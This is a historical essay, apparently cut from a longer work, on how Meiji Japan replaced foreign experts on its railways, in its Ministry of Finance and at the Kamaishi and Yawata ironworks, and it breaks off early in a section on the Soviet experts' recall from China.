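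By then Japanese crews were already building a railway through the hills from Kyoto to Ōtsu, on Lake Biwa. The line, begun in 1878, was only about 18 kilometres long, but it needed a 665-metre tunnel under Ōsakayama, a mountain near Kyoto. On 28 June 1880 they finished the tunnel, the first mountain railway tunnel that Japanese crews had built.

The British had supervised Japan's earlier railway tunnels, which passed under three rivers between Kobe and Osaka. Silt had raised the riverbeds well above the surrounding fields, so it was easier to go under them than over. The crews closed off half of a river, dug down from the surface, built that half of the tunnel and covered it. Then they sent the water over the finished half and built the other half.

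A mountain tunnel needed a different method, which Japanese miners already knew. Hayashi (1990), in *Traffic and Transport Technology*, reports that Inoue used miners from the Ikuno silver mine to dig the tunnel at Ōsakayama. Japanese farmers had also dug a long irrigation tunnel through the hills near Mount Fuji between 1666 and 1670. So the railway had to teach its crews much less about tunnelling than about locomotives.

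Historians agree that Japanese crews did the building but differ on how much foreigners designed. Harada writes that British engineers planned some of the bridges and that the Japanese did everything else. Hayashi writes that Inoue kept foreigners as advisers and as designers of both bridges and tunnels. A 2024 heritage listing by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), *大谷~大津間の開業時の鉄道遺構*, describes the surviving works near Ōtsu as the first that Japanese engineers and craftsmen built alone. That description is too strong for the line as a whole, since Harada and Hayashi both say foreigners designed bridges, though it is less clear who designed the tunnel.

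The next line, which was harder to build, ran 42.5 kilometres from Nagahama, on Lake Biwa, to Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan. According to a local history from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), it was the second line that Japanese engineers built without foreigners. Trains began running on both sides of the mountains in March 1882, and for two years passengers had to walk across the gap. The crews broke through the Yanagase tunnel in November 1883, and the whole line opened the following April.

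### Why locomotives took forty years

The railway's workshops built passenger and freight cars first. The Kobe works started making them in 1875 under a British superintendent, using wheels, axles and other metal parts from Britain. Japanese carpenters were good at the woodwork, and made some of it from the timbers of demolished castles. According to a British diplomatic report that Free cites, by 1885 Japan relied on foreign builders only for its locomotives.

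The workshops also repaired and sometimes altered locomotives. For the opening of the Kyoto line in 1877, the Kobe works rebuilt a British freight engine as an express passenger engine to pull the emperor's train. But building a locomotive from scratch required good steel and precisely machined parts, and Japan had hardly any industry that could supply them.

In 1893, the Kobe works completed the first locomotive built in Japan. Richard Trevithick, a grandson of the Cornish engineer who built the first working steam locomotive, supervised its construction. Free puts his pay at ¥675 a month. The design and most of the materials were foreign, and the work took two years. Hayashi regards the locomotive as handicraft. Its parts were not interchangeable with other engines' parts, so only the works that made it could repair it.

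The railways needed engines faster than Japan could build them. The economic historian Tang reports that the number of locomotives in Japan rose from 10 in 1872 to 1,924 in 1907, while the network grew from 29 to 7,152 kilometres. Most of the engines had to come from abroad, but British, American and German makers competed for the orders, so no single country could cut Japan off. Some foreign experts found a new role in this trade. *Trading Locomotives between the USA and Japan* describes how the trading firm Okura & Co. relied on a former oyatoi as its consulting engineer.

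In 1910 the government railways used a purchase of foreign locomotives to learn how to build them. Their engineers wrote one detailed specification, including the diameter of the driving wheels and a top speed of 96 kilometres an hour, and ordered 12 locomotives from Germany, 26 from the United States and 12 from Britain. The engines that arrived differed from one another. The British ones, for example, had no superheater, which heats steam further to get more work from the same coal. The railway's engineers and Japanese manufacturers took the engines apart, measured and tested every part, and made an exact copy. The next year they enlarged the boiler and the water tank.

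Harada dates fully domestic production of locomotives to 1912. Japanese engineers then designed new types for local conditions: the C51 for express trains in 1919 and the D50 for freight in 1923.

Two political changes probably helped. By 1907 the government had taken over the main private railways, so one buyer could place large orders for a standard engine. From 1911 it could also use tariffs to protect Japanese manufacturers. Either change would have been much less useful in 1893, when the Kobe works was making a single locomotive by hand.

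Japan had to repeat the process with electric locomotives. The first imports caused a lot of trouble, partly because their makers had built them for different operating conditions and their parts were not interchangeable. Japan produced its own model, the EF52, in 1928.

### The order of the steps

| Work | When Japanese staff or factories first did it | Years after the 1872 opening |
|---|---|---|
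| Building carriages with imported metal parts | 1875, under a British superintendent | 3 |
| Driving a train | 1879 | 6½ |
| Building a line with a mountain tunnel | 1878–80, with some foreign design | 8 |
| Building one locomotive | 1893, under a British engineer | 21 |
| Making locomotives entirely at home | 1912 | 40 |
| Designing a new locomotive for Japanese conditions | 1919 | 47 |

Japan's railways only roughly followed the order most people would expect, in which a country learns to operate a railway, then to build one, then to design and manufacture the equipment. Harada puts civil engineering slightly ahead of driving, and the Ōtsu line was under construction before any Japanese driver took out a train. Japan also copied locomotives before it designed its own. Hayashi's five stages put design before manufacture, so Japan's case fits them only if writing the specification counts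 as design.

How long each step took depended largely on the skills and industries Japan already had. Its miners could dig tunnels and its carpenters could build carriage bodies, but it could not build locomotives until the industries needed to make them had developed.

The government stopped depending on foreign staff in less than forty years, however. By the mid-1880s it could run and extend its railways with only a handful of foreigners, as long as someone would sell it engines.

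### Whether the railways got worse

The available evidence gives little sign that the service declined. Proof would require records of accidents, costs and delays from before and after about 1880, and the available evidence is less direct than that.

The railway had not been especially well run under the foreigners. Edmund Holtham, a British engineer who arrived in 1873, called the first line "a model almost of what things should not be". It took two and a half years to build, although it was only 18 miles long and crossed flat land. Free compares it with the American Central Pacific Railroad, which built its first 18 miles in thirteen months with an equally inexperienced workforce. The Yokohama line and the one from Kobe to Osaka cost more than twice the £300,000 the government had set aside for them. Workers laid the single track down the middle of a roadbed meant for two, and later had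 to move all of it.

The foreigners were not to blame for all of this. The Japanese army refused to let the railway cross its land in Tokyo, which forced the builders onto a causeway in the bay and delayed the opening by five months. Free suspects that Japanese officials rather than engineers insisted on putting the track in the middle.

Safety was also imperfect when the foreign staff was at its largest. In February 1877, as the emperor's train returned from the ceremonies for the Kyoto line, wrongly set points at Osaka sent it swerving through a siding at about 35 miles an hour. The British traffic manager put his head out of the window and narrowly missed hitting a signal box.

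The Japanese crews did reasonably well by comparison. They completed the Ōsakayama tunnel within about two and a half years of starting the Ōtsu line, roughly the time the British had needed for the flat route to Yokohama, although the later crews had the advantage of years of practice. The network also grew, from about 105 kilometres of government railway in 1877, when 120 foreigners worked on it, to about 2,250 kilometres of government and private railway by 1890.

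Quality may have improved more slowly. In 1894 Francis Trevithick, Richard's brother and another of the railway's British engineers, complained that the points and signals were "a good many years behind the Railway Age" and that badly laid track through the stations slowed trains. He had an interest in showing that Japan still needed men like him, but Free finds similar faults in the layouts of the 1870s. The Japanese managers seem to have inherited these problems and been slow to fix them.

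The railway bureau could also choose when each foreigner left. It could let the drivers and surveyors go once it had Japanese replacements, and keep the locomotive engineers for as long as it needed them.

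## Japan's Ministry of Finance: foreign advisers who could be overruled

The railway bureau hired foreigners mostly for practical work such as driving trains and surveying lines. The Ministry of Finance also hired them to advise on policy, so it had to settle who would decide when an adviser knew more about banking than the officials did. The ministry kept the decisions for itself, and in 1876 it rejected an adviser's warning that turned out to be largely right.

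Ericson counts 27 foreigners on the ministry's payroll in 1874, including technicians as well as advisers. Sixteen were British, seven American and four of other nationalities. The number stayed in double figures through the 1870s, then fell to two by 1889 and zero by 1893.

### Alexander Shand's work

Alexander Shand, a Scottish banker, had become acting manager of a British bank's Yokohama branch at 20. The ministry hired him in 1872, when he was 28, and paid him ¥450 a month. A year later it raised this to ¥500, with another ¥70 for housing. He earned about as much as the men who could overrule him. NatWest Group's *Alexander Allan Shand* puts a government minister's pay at ¥500, while Ericson gives a range of ¥400 to ¥800 for top officials.

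Shand's position was much lower than his pay suggested. In a study of Shand's criticisms of Japan's banks, Okada Shunpei notes that Shand's contract made him secretary to the head of the Paper Currency Bureau, which supervised the banks. He wrote reports and opinions for his Japanese superior, who decided what to do about them.

Shand's first large task was to write a manual of bank bookkeeping. His colleagues translated the draft as he finished it, and the ministry published it in five volumes in 1873. It was Japan's first guide to Western bank accounting, and two years later the ministry changed its own bookkeeping to follow it.

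In April 1874 the ministry opened a school where Shand taught bookkeeping, banking and economics, partly from John Stuart Mill's *Principles of Political Economy*. The first class was ten ministry officials, and twenty fee-paying students joined in 1875, according to a history by Japan's Ministry of Finance. The school trained 341 people in five years, of whom 181 went to work in banks, 118 in the ministry and 42 in local government. Shand taught there only until early 1877, so his Japanese colleagues ran the school without him for its last two years.

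Shand also carried out Japan's first Western-style bank inspection, at the First National Bank, after the merchant house of Ono, one of the bank's major shareholders, collapsed in November 1874. Ericson and NatWest Group date the inspection to 1874, but Shand's report, quoted by Okada, uses a balance sheet from the end of February 1875. Shand found that only 9 of the bank's 59 current accounts belonged to merchants. Shibusawa Eiichi, who ran the bank, was afraid that merchants would write cheques for more than they had, but Shand thought him too cautious.

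Shand made a mistake of his own in the same report when he calculated that the bank's reserves were about ¥167,000 short. Shibusawa knew far less about banking than Shand but more about this bank, and he explained how it had entered some silver dollars in its books. Shand then issued a correction stating that the bank had about ¥108,000 more than it needed.

The officials often took Shand's advice. In 1875 he opposed a plan to open an exchange office in Shanghai and circulate Japanese silver there, because the city already had so many banks that they hardly made a profit. The office never opened, and Okada thinks Shand's opinion was part of the reason.

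### The 1876 dispute over banknotes

Japan's national banks were private companies with permission to issue banknotes. Itō Hirobumi had studied the American system in 1871 and had persuaded the ministry to copy it before Shand arrived. Yoshida Kiyonari, a ministry official who had studied in London and the United States, had argued for a central bank like the Bank of England.

Under the law of 1872, a bank put 60 per cent of its capital into government bonds. It deposited these with the ministry and received banknotes of the same value to lend. It held the other 40 per cent in gold, because anyone with a note could demand gold for it.

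Japan was importing more than it exported, and gold was rising in value against silver around the world, so people took the notes straight back to the banks and asked for gold. The value of notes in circulation fell from ¥1.35 million in June 1874 to about ¥60,000 two years later. Only four banks had opened, and one never issued a note.

The government's larger problem at the time was the hereditary stipends it still paid to the samurai, which had taken 28 per cent of state spending in 1871–72. In August 1876 it replaced the stipends with bonds, eventually worth ¥174 million. If the former samurai all tried to sell their bonds, the price would collapse and many of them would be ruined.

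The ministry dealt with both problems by changing the banking law. Banks could now put 80 per cent of their capital into government bonds, including the samurai's, and they could redeem their banknotes in government paper money instead of gold. Nobody had to exchange that paper money for gold or silver. Former samurai could pool their bonds to found a bank, collect the interest on the bonds and also lend out the bank's notes.

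Shand objected strongly. Okada summarizes his written opinion, which made three main points:

- The new notes were deceptive. Shand compared them to a conjuror's trick, because a customer who asked to convert one would only receive another piece of inconvertible paper.
- Two bodies could now issue too much money, the government and the banks. Business would seem to prosper for a while, and then prices would rise.
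- Britain, France and Germany were all moving towards a single bank of issue. Japan should do the same, under government control, and the government should take the profit.

Tokunō Ryōsuke, the head of the bureau and Shand's superior, replied that Shand had looked only at the surface of the law and did not understand its purpose, which was to support the samurai and provide the country with credit. The kind of central bank Shand wanted would also have had to withdraw inconvertible notes, which would have left less for the samurai. The government went ahead with the law.

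Tokunō and Shand disagreed mainly about priorities. Tokunō's reply, as Okada and Ericson report it, did not show that Shand was wrong about inflation. Shand was also not telling the ministry anything that only a foreigner could know. Yoshida had argued for a central bank five years earlier, and in April 1875 another Japanese official had proposed ending the banks' right to issue notes. Tokunō could probably have rejected the same advice from a Japanese expert.

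Shand left in February 1877, about six months after the new law. He had asked to end his contract early, and the government gave him a bonus of ¥700.

### What it cost to overrule Shand

The supply of paper money grew by about half over the next three years. The table shows the ministry's year-end figures in millions of yen. The totals for 1876 and 1877 include a small amount in old notes from the feudal domains.

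| Year | Government notes | National banknotes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 | 105.3 | 1.7 | 107.5 |
| 1877 | 105.9 | 13.4 | 119.3 |
| 1878 | 139.4 | 26.3 | 165.7 |
| 1879 | 130.3 | 34.0 | 164.4 |
| 1880 | 124.9 | 34.4 | 159.4 |
| 1881 | 118.9 | 34.4 | 153.3 |

In the mid-1870s a paper yen was worth about as much as a silver dollar. By March 1879 a silver dollar cost ¥1.27 in paper, and by April 1881 it cost ¥1.80. The ministry sold more than ¥9 million of its silver to hold the price down, but the price rose again when the sales stopped. Rice also became much more expensive.

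Shand had predicted the inflation, but the banking law was not its only cause. In 1877 former samurai in Satsuma rebelled, and the government paid for the war with ¥27 million of its own notes and ¥15 million borrowed from a new national bank. The ministry's history treats the war money as the main cause of the inflation. Apart from the war loan, national banknotes grew by about ¥17 million between 1876 and 1879, roughly 30 per cent of the total increase in paper money. The government could have printed money for the war under any banking law, although the new law gave it a convenient lender.

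The timing doesn't quite fit Shand's theory either. He held that money loses value as its quantity increases, but the paper yen fell furthest in 1880 and 1881, when the quantity was already shrinking. The ministry's history cites other influences, including speculation and the end of a ban on selling the samurai's bonds in September 1878.

The inflation hurt the people the new law was supposed to protect. Their bonds paid fixed interest in paper yen, which bought less each year. For a time, the ministry supported the bonds' price by buying them at ¥82 for each ¥100 of face value. After it stopped in late 1879, the price fell into the 70s and then the 60s. Farmers did well for a while because they paid a fixed land tax and sold their rice for more.

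Keeping out foreign influence also limited the possible remedies. In 1880 Ōkuma Shigenobu, who had long been finance minister, proposed borrowing ¥50 million abroad to replace the paper money with coin. According to Okada's study of Ōkuma's policies, the government was so wary of foreign debt that it refused and resolved to rely on the nation's own efforts and savings. Matsukata Masayoshi, who became finance minister in 1881, withdrew paper money without the loan. Prices fell sharply, and many farmers lost their land because they could no longer pay the tax.

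In 1882 the Japanese government adopted the main part of Shand's advice, which it had rejected six years earlier, by founding a central bank that was to be the only issuer of notes. It could do so because it had kept the power to change its mind, and by then many more of its own people understood banking.

Some of Shand's advice may not have suited Japan, so it does not follow that the ministry should simply have obeyed him. He also taught that banks should make short loans, take security and hold plenty of government bonds. Hotori Eiji (2010), in a comparison of Japanese and Scottish banking, offers the hypothesis that this cautious style did not take root because Japan's industry was growing so fast. Japanese banks ended up lending more boldly, as banks in Glasgow had done. If this hypothesis is correct, Japanese bankers ignored some of Shand's advice because it did not suit their customers.

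### How the ministry kept control

The ministry used the short contracts common across the Meiji government. These contracts were especially useful with advisers, because an official could wait for one to expire instead of proving that the adviser had done something wrong. Extraterritoriality shielded advisers from Japanese courts, so refusing to renew a contract was one of the few sanctions available.

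It also put advisers under Japanese officials and had them work in writing. Shand could be blunt about the banking law, but his opinion had no force until a Japanese official acted on it. Even the inspections he recommended lapsed. The 1872 law allowed independent bank inspections, but Ericson reports that the authorities never used this power again.

Hiring advisers of several nationalities gave the ministry more than one source of information. Alexander von Siebold, the German interpreter, sent Ōkuma about thirty reports and translations in the late 1870s, including a translation of Germany's 1875 banking law. George Williams, an American, sent at least as many, on subjects from American gold production to Turkish bonds. Siebold also took Matsukata to see the National Bank of Belgium in 1878. Japan later based its central bank on the Belgian one rather than the British one, which Shand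 preferred.

Ōkuma could choose between his advisers' recommendations, but he relied on them to tell him what was happening in Europe, so an adviser could influence a decision by leaving something out. There is no sign that Siebold or Williams did this, and officials who had lived abroad, like Yoshida, might have noticed if they had.

Thomas Kinder was the main exception to the rule that foreigners advised and Japanese decided. In 1870 the government made him head of the new Mint at Osaka, where he supervised foreign assayers, metallurgists and melting-room superintendents. The government had good reason to put a British expert in charge, because coins had to have exactly the right weight and purity, and foreign diplomats had been complaining about bad Japanese money.

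Even so, Kinder ran a factory and did not make monetary policy. Ministers in Tokyo decided in 1871 to adopt a gold standard, as Itō had recommended. They consulted foreign diplomats and a British banker, who persuaded them to keep a silver yen for foreign trade.

Kinder left in 1875, and the Mint may have suffered for a time. In July 1887 a Royal Mint official in London wrote that the management at Osaka had seemed much more satisfactory since 1881 than in the few years before. One letter is thin evidence, but it suggests that replacing the Mint's foreign management was harder than replacing foreign drivers on the railways. The Mint still had a British technical adviser and a British engineer in 1887, so it had replaced its foreign head well before it replaced all its foreign specialists.

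### When the ministry still needed foreigners

George Williams had been a banker and a customs official in Washington. The ministry hired him in 1871 to advise the minister and the head of the Taxation Bureau, at $10,000 a year. A dollar was worth about a yen, so he earned roughly ¥830 a month, more than the highest Japanese officials.

The ministry meant to let Williams go in 1874, and it declined to renew the contract of his assistant, who cost $8,000 a year. But in October officials wrote that they were in the middle of studying tax laws, beginning with customs duties, and that releasing Williams would be a "hindrance." They extended his contract for a year.

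This was a mild form of dependence. The officials expected the work to go less well without Williams, but they did not suggest that the ministry would stop collecting taxes. They had to justify a very large salary, so they had some reason to exaggerate how much they needed him. Still, they had set a date for ending the arrangement and then found that their own people were not ready. They could afford the extra year's pay that the delay cost them.

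Borrowing abroad took much longer to master, and the first attempt went badly. In late 1869 the government authorised an Englishman, Horatio Nelson Lay, to raise £1 million for railways and other purposes. Officials thought he and his friends would lend the money privately at 12 per cent. Instead, Lay advertised bonds to the public in London at 9 per cent, secured on Japan's customs revenue, and the ministry found out from a report in *The Times*. Lay's side had drafted his instructions in vague terms. The government paid him £70,000 to end the contract, but it could not buy back the bonds and had to honour them.

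In 1872 the government sent Yoshida abroad to negotiate another loan, with Williams to help him. In January 1873 they raised £2.4 million in London at 7 per cent. The government still used foreign expertise, but one of its own officials now led the talks.

Shand returned to this kind of work more than twenty years after he left the ministry. He had joined a London bank that later became part of Parr's Bank. In 1898 Takahashi Korekiyo, deputy governor of the Yokohama Specie Bank, which handled Japan's foreign exchange, asked him about raising a loan. Takahashi had once been Shand's messenger boy in Yokohama and then his student. Shand helped Japan sell bonds in London between 1899 and 1907, and in New York during the Russo-Japanese War. Ericson quotes two historians who found that Shand was the only Westerner the Japanese consulted at every stage.

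By then the ministry had no foreigners on its payroll, but Japan still needed foreign lenders and someone those lenders trusted. Shand worked for a bank that was arranging the loans, so he was no longer a disinterested adviser. Takahashi was in a much better position than the officials who had dealt with Lay, because he had learned banking from Shand and could judge the terms Shand brought him.

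## Ironworks at Kamaishi and Yawata: foreign designs that failed and Japanese engineers who rebuilt them

The Japanese government twice bought a modern ironworks from abroad, first a British one for Kamaishi, in the north-east, and later a German one for Yawata, in the south-west. Each stopped operating within about two years of making its first iron. Japanese engineers eventually got both working, but Kamaishi's large furnaces stood idle for twelve years and Yawata's for nearly two.

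A blast furnace is a tall, brick-lined tower that turns iron ore into liquid iron. Workers tip ore and fuel in at the top, and engines blow hot air in through nozzles near the bottom. The burning fuel strips the oxygen from the ore and melts the iron, which collects at the bottom beneath a layer of molten waste called slag. The fuel is either charcoal or coke, which is coal baked without air. The fuel must also be strong enough to hold up everything above it. If it crumbles, the dust blocks the air, the bottom of the furnace cools, and the iron and slag set solid. Workers may then have to dig the furnace out by hand.

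### Kamaishi under British engineers

In 1857, before any foreigners came to Kamaishi, the samurai engineer Ōshima Takatō built a blast furnace there from a Dutch book on casting cannon. According to *Historical Development of Blast Furnace Technologies* (Kanoshima, 2010), it burned charcoal, used a water wheel to work its bellows and eventually made nearly two tonnes of iron a day.

In 1874 the Ministry of Public Works took over the site and considered two plans. Ōshima proposed five small furnaces, each making 5 or 6 tonnes a day, with horses to pull the ore wagons. Louis Bianchie, a German employed by the ministry, proposed two furnaces, each making 25 tonnes a day, and a steam railway. The ministry chose Bianchie's plan and sent Ōshima to a mine in another prefecture. It then ordered the furnaces, locomotives and rails from Britain and hired British engineers and foremen to set them up.

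The first furnace started in September 1880 and ran well for 97 days, making about 1,500 tonnes of iron. But it needed some 37 tonnes of charcoal a day, twice what the planners had expected. In December a fire destroyed the charcoal stores and the furnace had to stop. The next spring another fire burned about 20,000 of the trees meant for charcoal.

The second run began in February 1882. By then most of the British had gone, and Yamada Jun'an, who had studied mining in London, was in charge, with two foreigners to help. After two weeks the furnace was making 30 tonnes a day. Then the soft charcoal began to crumble. The crew switched to coke, which was also poor, and fed in large lumps of unroasted ore. In September, after 196 days, the contents of the furnace solidified.

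The ministry closed the works that December, mainly because one of its engineers had reported that the ore and the charcoal forests would soon run out. He was wrong about the ore. Kuwahara Masashi, a graduate of the ministry's college who worked at Kamaishi, had just estimated that the ore would last at least 15 years, and in 1890 geologists found several million tonnes.

Onodera (2002), in *Background of the technology transfer failure at Kamaishi iron mill*, suspects that officials froze the furnace on purpose. According to a 1921 memoir, the last manager had workers throw in raw ore in lumps of about 12 centimetres or more, when Japanese ironmakers normally used pieces of about 1.5 centimetres. A frozen furnace would have given the ministry a technical excuse to close a works that was losing money. However, the memoir's author was praising Ōshima Takatō and had some reason to blame the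 people who ran the works without him. According to an official report from 1893, the managers used raw ore and bad coke to save money. Onodera concedes that the documents are not enough to settle the matter. On either account, Japanese managers, not the British, probably gave the order that froze the furnace.

The works also had too few customers. In 1879 Curt Netto, a German who taught mining at the University of Tokyo, told his students that Japan did not yet use enough iron to support an iron industry. The government followed another foreigner's advice about the furnaces and built them despite Netto's view of the market.

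### Starting again with small furnaces

Nobody wanted to buy the whole works. Finance minister Matsukata Masayoshi persuaded Tanaka Chōbei, a merchant who supplied the army and navy, to borrow part of it and use up 5,000 tonnes of roasted ore the ministry had left behind. Tanaka's men did not know how to run a 25-tonne furnace, so they built two charcoal furnaces that made a few tonnes a day.

They started in January 1885, and the furnaces froze again and again. They finally kept one going on 16 October 1886, at the 48th or 49th attempt, depending on the account. Hayashi (1990), in *Transfer and Self-Reliance in Iron and Steel Technology*, attributes much of the success to ore that the ministry's managers had rejected as inferior. Tanaka bought the site the next year. By 1891 he had five small furnaces making a total of 25 tonnes a day, nearly what Ōshima had proposed in 1874.

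Tanaka could now afford to try one of the big British furnaces. He hired Noro Kageyoshi, a professor of metallurgy who had trained in Tokyo, London and Freiberg, as his adviser. Noro had the inside of the furnace widened and added a separate chimney for the stoves that heated the air. In 1894 the furnace became the first in Japan to run successfully on coke, made from Hokkaidō coal. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment puts Tanaka's output that year at 13,000 tonnes, or 65 per cent of Japan's pig iron, the crude iron that comes out of a blast furnace.

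### Yawata under German command

The government still had to import nearly all its steel, and war with China in 1894–95 made it anxious about supplies, so it decided to build a works that would make both iron and steel. The original plan, which Noro helped to draft, was to start with furnaces of 60 tonnes a day, learn to use Japanese ore and coal, and expand later. The project's technical director was Ōshima Michitarō, whose father, Takatō, had lost his job for wanting to start small. Michitarō went abroad to buy the equipment and was struck by how fast foreign steelmaking was growing. He gave the whole contract to the German firm Gutehoffnungshütte and replaced the small furnaces in the plan with two of 160 tonnes.

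The Ministry of Finance had kept its foreign advisers under Japanese officials, but Yawata put a foreign engineer above its Japanese staff. Nagashima Osamu's 2008 study of the works' staff quotes rules from January 1901 that put a single works manager in charge of all production and required Japanese staff to obey him. The manager was Gustav Toppe, the senior German engineer, and only the director of the works ranked above him. Toppe earned ¥19,200 a year, nearly five times the director's salary. Two other German engineers and 16 foremen and fitters worked at Yawata at various times.

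The first furnace started on 5 February 1901. Over 538 days it averaged 76.5 tonnes of iron a day, less than half what its designers had promised, and burned nearly two tonnes of coke for each tonne.

Yawata also embarrassed the government in public. In November 1901, members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, waited almost an hour at the opening ceremony to see any iron. The navy, which wanted money for its own steelworks at Kure, had offered the guests a cheap trip there by warship to watch shells bounce off Japanese armour plate. Nagashima, in a 2005 article on how foreigners saw Yawata, argues that the Japanese press and politicians judged the works too harshly. British and German observers admired the equipment and expected problems at the start.

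The harsh verdict mattered because Yawata had run out of money. Its director, Wada Tsunashirō, had spent funds meant for machines already on order, hoping the Diet would cover the shortfall. The Diet refused, and Wada lost his post. In July 1902 the works shut the furnace down to stop the losses.

### What Noro found

The Germans left gradually. Ten foreigners still worked at Yawata at the end of 1902 and eight at the end of 1903, some of them on steel rather than iron. Most of the remaining contracts ended in March 1904. War with Russia had begun the month before, and the government wanted iron at once. On 6 April a Japanese crew relit the furnace, using bought coke because the works' own new ovens were not ready. After ten days a long interruption in the air supply let the furnace cool, and the crew gave up after 18 days.

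The new director, Nakamura Yūjirō, asked Noro to find out what was wrong. Noro worked from a detailed report by Hattori Susumu, the head of the iron department and a former student. The table draws on Kanoshima's account of what Noro found.

| Fault | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The bottom of the furnace was too wide, and the air nozzles stuck out 70 centimetres into it | The edges stayed cold, so slag set there and damaged the nozzles. Each stop to replace one cooled the furnace further | Narrow the bottom from 4 metres to 3.6, and fit shorter, thinner nozzles |
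| The coke came from a single kind of coal and was weak | It broke under the weight above it and blocked the air | Wash the coal and blend several kinds |
| The air-heating stoves and the boilers shared a chimney | The boilers could not give the blowing engines full power | Build the boilers their own chimney |
| The mixture of materials produced sticky slag | The slag was slow to drain and set easily | Change the mixture so that the slag ran freely |

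Noro had dealt with the same chimney fault at Kamaishi ten years earlier.

The furnace started for the third time in July 1904. The slag still caused trouble at first, but by December the furnace was making about 150 tonnes a day and using over a third less coke for each tonne of iron. It ran until 1910. Noro also altered the second furnace, which the Germans had designed to the same plan. Yoneyama (1999), in *Japanese Steel Engineers*, reports that the second furnace started in February 1905 and exceeded its official capacity within a month.

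### Whose fault it was

Yoneyama mostly blames the foreigners. He argues that the British cared only about selling equipment, that the Germans looked down on the Japanese, and that both trusted their own methods too much to study the local materials. Some of the German designs were bad. The long nozzles failed in Germany too, and according to Hayashi, the designer of Yawata's steel furnaces admitted to a Japanese engineer that nobody had tested the design.

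But Japanese officials chose the large furnaces at both works, against the advice of Japanese engineers who wanted to start small. They were also partly responsible for the bad coke. Ōshima Michitarō had warned that Yawata must test its coal before anyone designed the ovens, but the works had only just bought its coal mine and so did not do the tests in time. It also spent the money for proper ovens on other things and built temporary ones from ordinary red brick, which fell apart faster than workers could repair them. In 1900 a chemical company in Osaka had shown that the same coal could make usable coke if it was washed and packed tightly. Kanoshima thinks this news reached Yawata but nobody there took it in.

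Nagashima points out that the standard history largely adopts Noro's view. Noro had helped write the plan that Ōshima Michitarō discarded, so he was not a neutral judge of the larger one.

Yawata's furnace did badly for 17 months while the foreign staff was at its largest and had formal command, so the works did not fail because it dismissed its experts too soon. The experts' departure may have made the second attempt harder at both Kamaishi and Yawata, since both crews had little or no foreign help when their furnaces froze. But the Germans at Yawata had not corrected the faults while they were there, so it is hard to see why keeping them another year would have helped.

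The evidence best supports the third explanation, that the foreigners did not know the local conditions. Japan had hardly any of the coal that makes strong coke, and a 160-tonne furnace needs much stronger coke than a 5-tonne one. British and German engineers had trained where good coke was easy to get. Few people in Japan knew how to solve this problem either, but Noro had been experimenting with Japanese coal since 1885. He was the better expert for this furnace, even though the Germans had much more experience with furnaces in general.

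Noro also had many capable engineers to work with. In 1902 Yawata employed more than 20 Japanese engineers and about 60 assistant engineers. Shimizu (2010), in *The Establishment of the State-Owned Yawata Steel Works (2)*, notes that Noro, Ōshima Michitarō and several of their colleagues had studied at the mining academy in Freiberg. The works had also insisted on having its own workers build the German furnaces under German foremen, so that it could design and build the third itself. That furnace opened in 1909.

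The Tata steelworks in India, which opened in 1911 with American managers, made the change much more slowly. It still employed 115 foreign technicians in 1930, and an American headed the plant until at least 1937.

### What the failures cost

Yawata lost money every year until 1910, when it made a surplus of ¥52,003. By Shimizu's figures, its earlier operating losses came to about ¥11 million. The cost of building it grew from ¥4 million to more than ¥40 million, whereas a works of that size elsewhere cost ¥12–15 million. The failed furnace explains only part of this, because the government also kept enlarging the plans, and the army and navy ordered many kinds of steel in small, expensive batches.

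Kamaishi's closure did less harm because Japan used so little iron. But the country lost a lot of time, as twenty years passed between the ministry's decision to build the big furnaces and the first successful use of one.

Japan could bear these losses mainly because it could still buy iron and steel abroad. Foreign steel was cheap, partly because the unequal treaties had kept tariffs low, and the railways and shipyards kept importing it while Yawata's furnace was shut down. Even around 1912, Japan made only about a third of the steel it used. If the railways and the navy had relied on Yawata's furnace alone, the government could hardly have waited two years for Noro to repair it and would have had to ask the Germans to come back on whatever terms they wanted.

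They would probably have come, since Yawata had stayed on good terms with them. In 1912 it sent about twenty engineers and workmen to Germany for training, some of them to Gutehoffnungshütte. Yawata also came to depend on China for most of its ore and, from about 1910, for the coal that finally made its coke strong enough for larger furnaces.

The Hanyang ironworks in China, which started in 1894, had much the same trouble with coke. When the money ran out, its managers borrowed from a German trading house and then from Japan, and eventually had to accept Japanese advisers. The engineering adviser was Ōshima Michitarō.

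## The Soviet recall of experts from China in 1960 and the damage it did

Most of the Soviet experts in China left within about a month of the recall in July 1960, which halted many projects. Chinese industrial output fell by nearly half over the next two years, but most of that decline had other causes.

### Japanese technicians in Manchuria

Before the Soviet experts arrived, Japanese people in Manchuria had helped the Communists run Chinese industry. Japan controlled Manchuria from 1932 to 1945 and built many of its mines, railways and factories. When the Communists took over, thousands of Japanese still lived there. Some had chosen to stay, some had missed the ships home, and the previous government had kept others because it needed their skills.

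*Reconstructing China* (King, 2015) uses Chinese Foreign Ministry files to examine how the new government employed Japanese people in the north-east. Officials estimated in September 1949 that 34,000 Japanese lived there, and lowered the figure to 20,797 the next June. More than a third were family members. King counts at least 2,400 technicians and skilled workers, at a time when China had at most a few hundred Soviet technicians.

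At the Hegang coal mine, Japanese workers introduced longwall mining, in which miners cut the whole face of a seam in a single slice. Officials found it safer and more efficient, and extended it to other mines. Akita Shun, a metallurgical engineer, helped develop a steel drill that officials credited with raising output by 40 per cent where miners used it. Seki Hiroyuki, a ceramics engineer, trained young Chinese researchers and translated Japanese textbooks for them.

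Some Chinese workers preferred Japanese methods to Soviet ones. In October 1949 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, described an old riveter in Dalian whose storage tanks leaked. A Soviet manager explained to him more than a dozen times that in winter he should heat the tanks before riveting them. The riveter retorted that the Japanese had run the railway for forty years without doing that.

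The party delayed the departure of skilled Japanese and put some in charge of important plants, but sent most of them home in 1953. *The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954*, a website on the period, puts the number repatriated by then at about 30,000, which probably includes Japanese from other parts of China. Soviet experts had begun to arrive in large numbers in late 1952, so China did not yet have to manage without foreigners.

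### What the Soviet experts did

In 1955 Li Fuchun, China's chief economic planner, described how Soviet experts helped build a large plant. They surveyed the geology, helped choose the site, designed the plant, supplied the equipment and directed construction. They stayed until the plant was running and then helped it make new products. According to the CIA's *Dependence of Communist China on the Soviet Bloc for Industrial Development* (1961), the construction teams often included foremen, geologists, draughtsmen and even welders. Other experts advised ministries and planning commissions, or taught in Chinese institutions.

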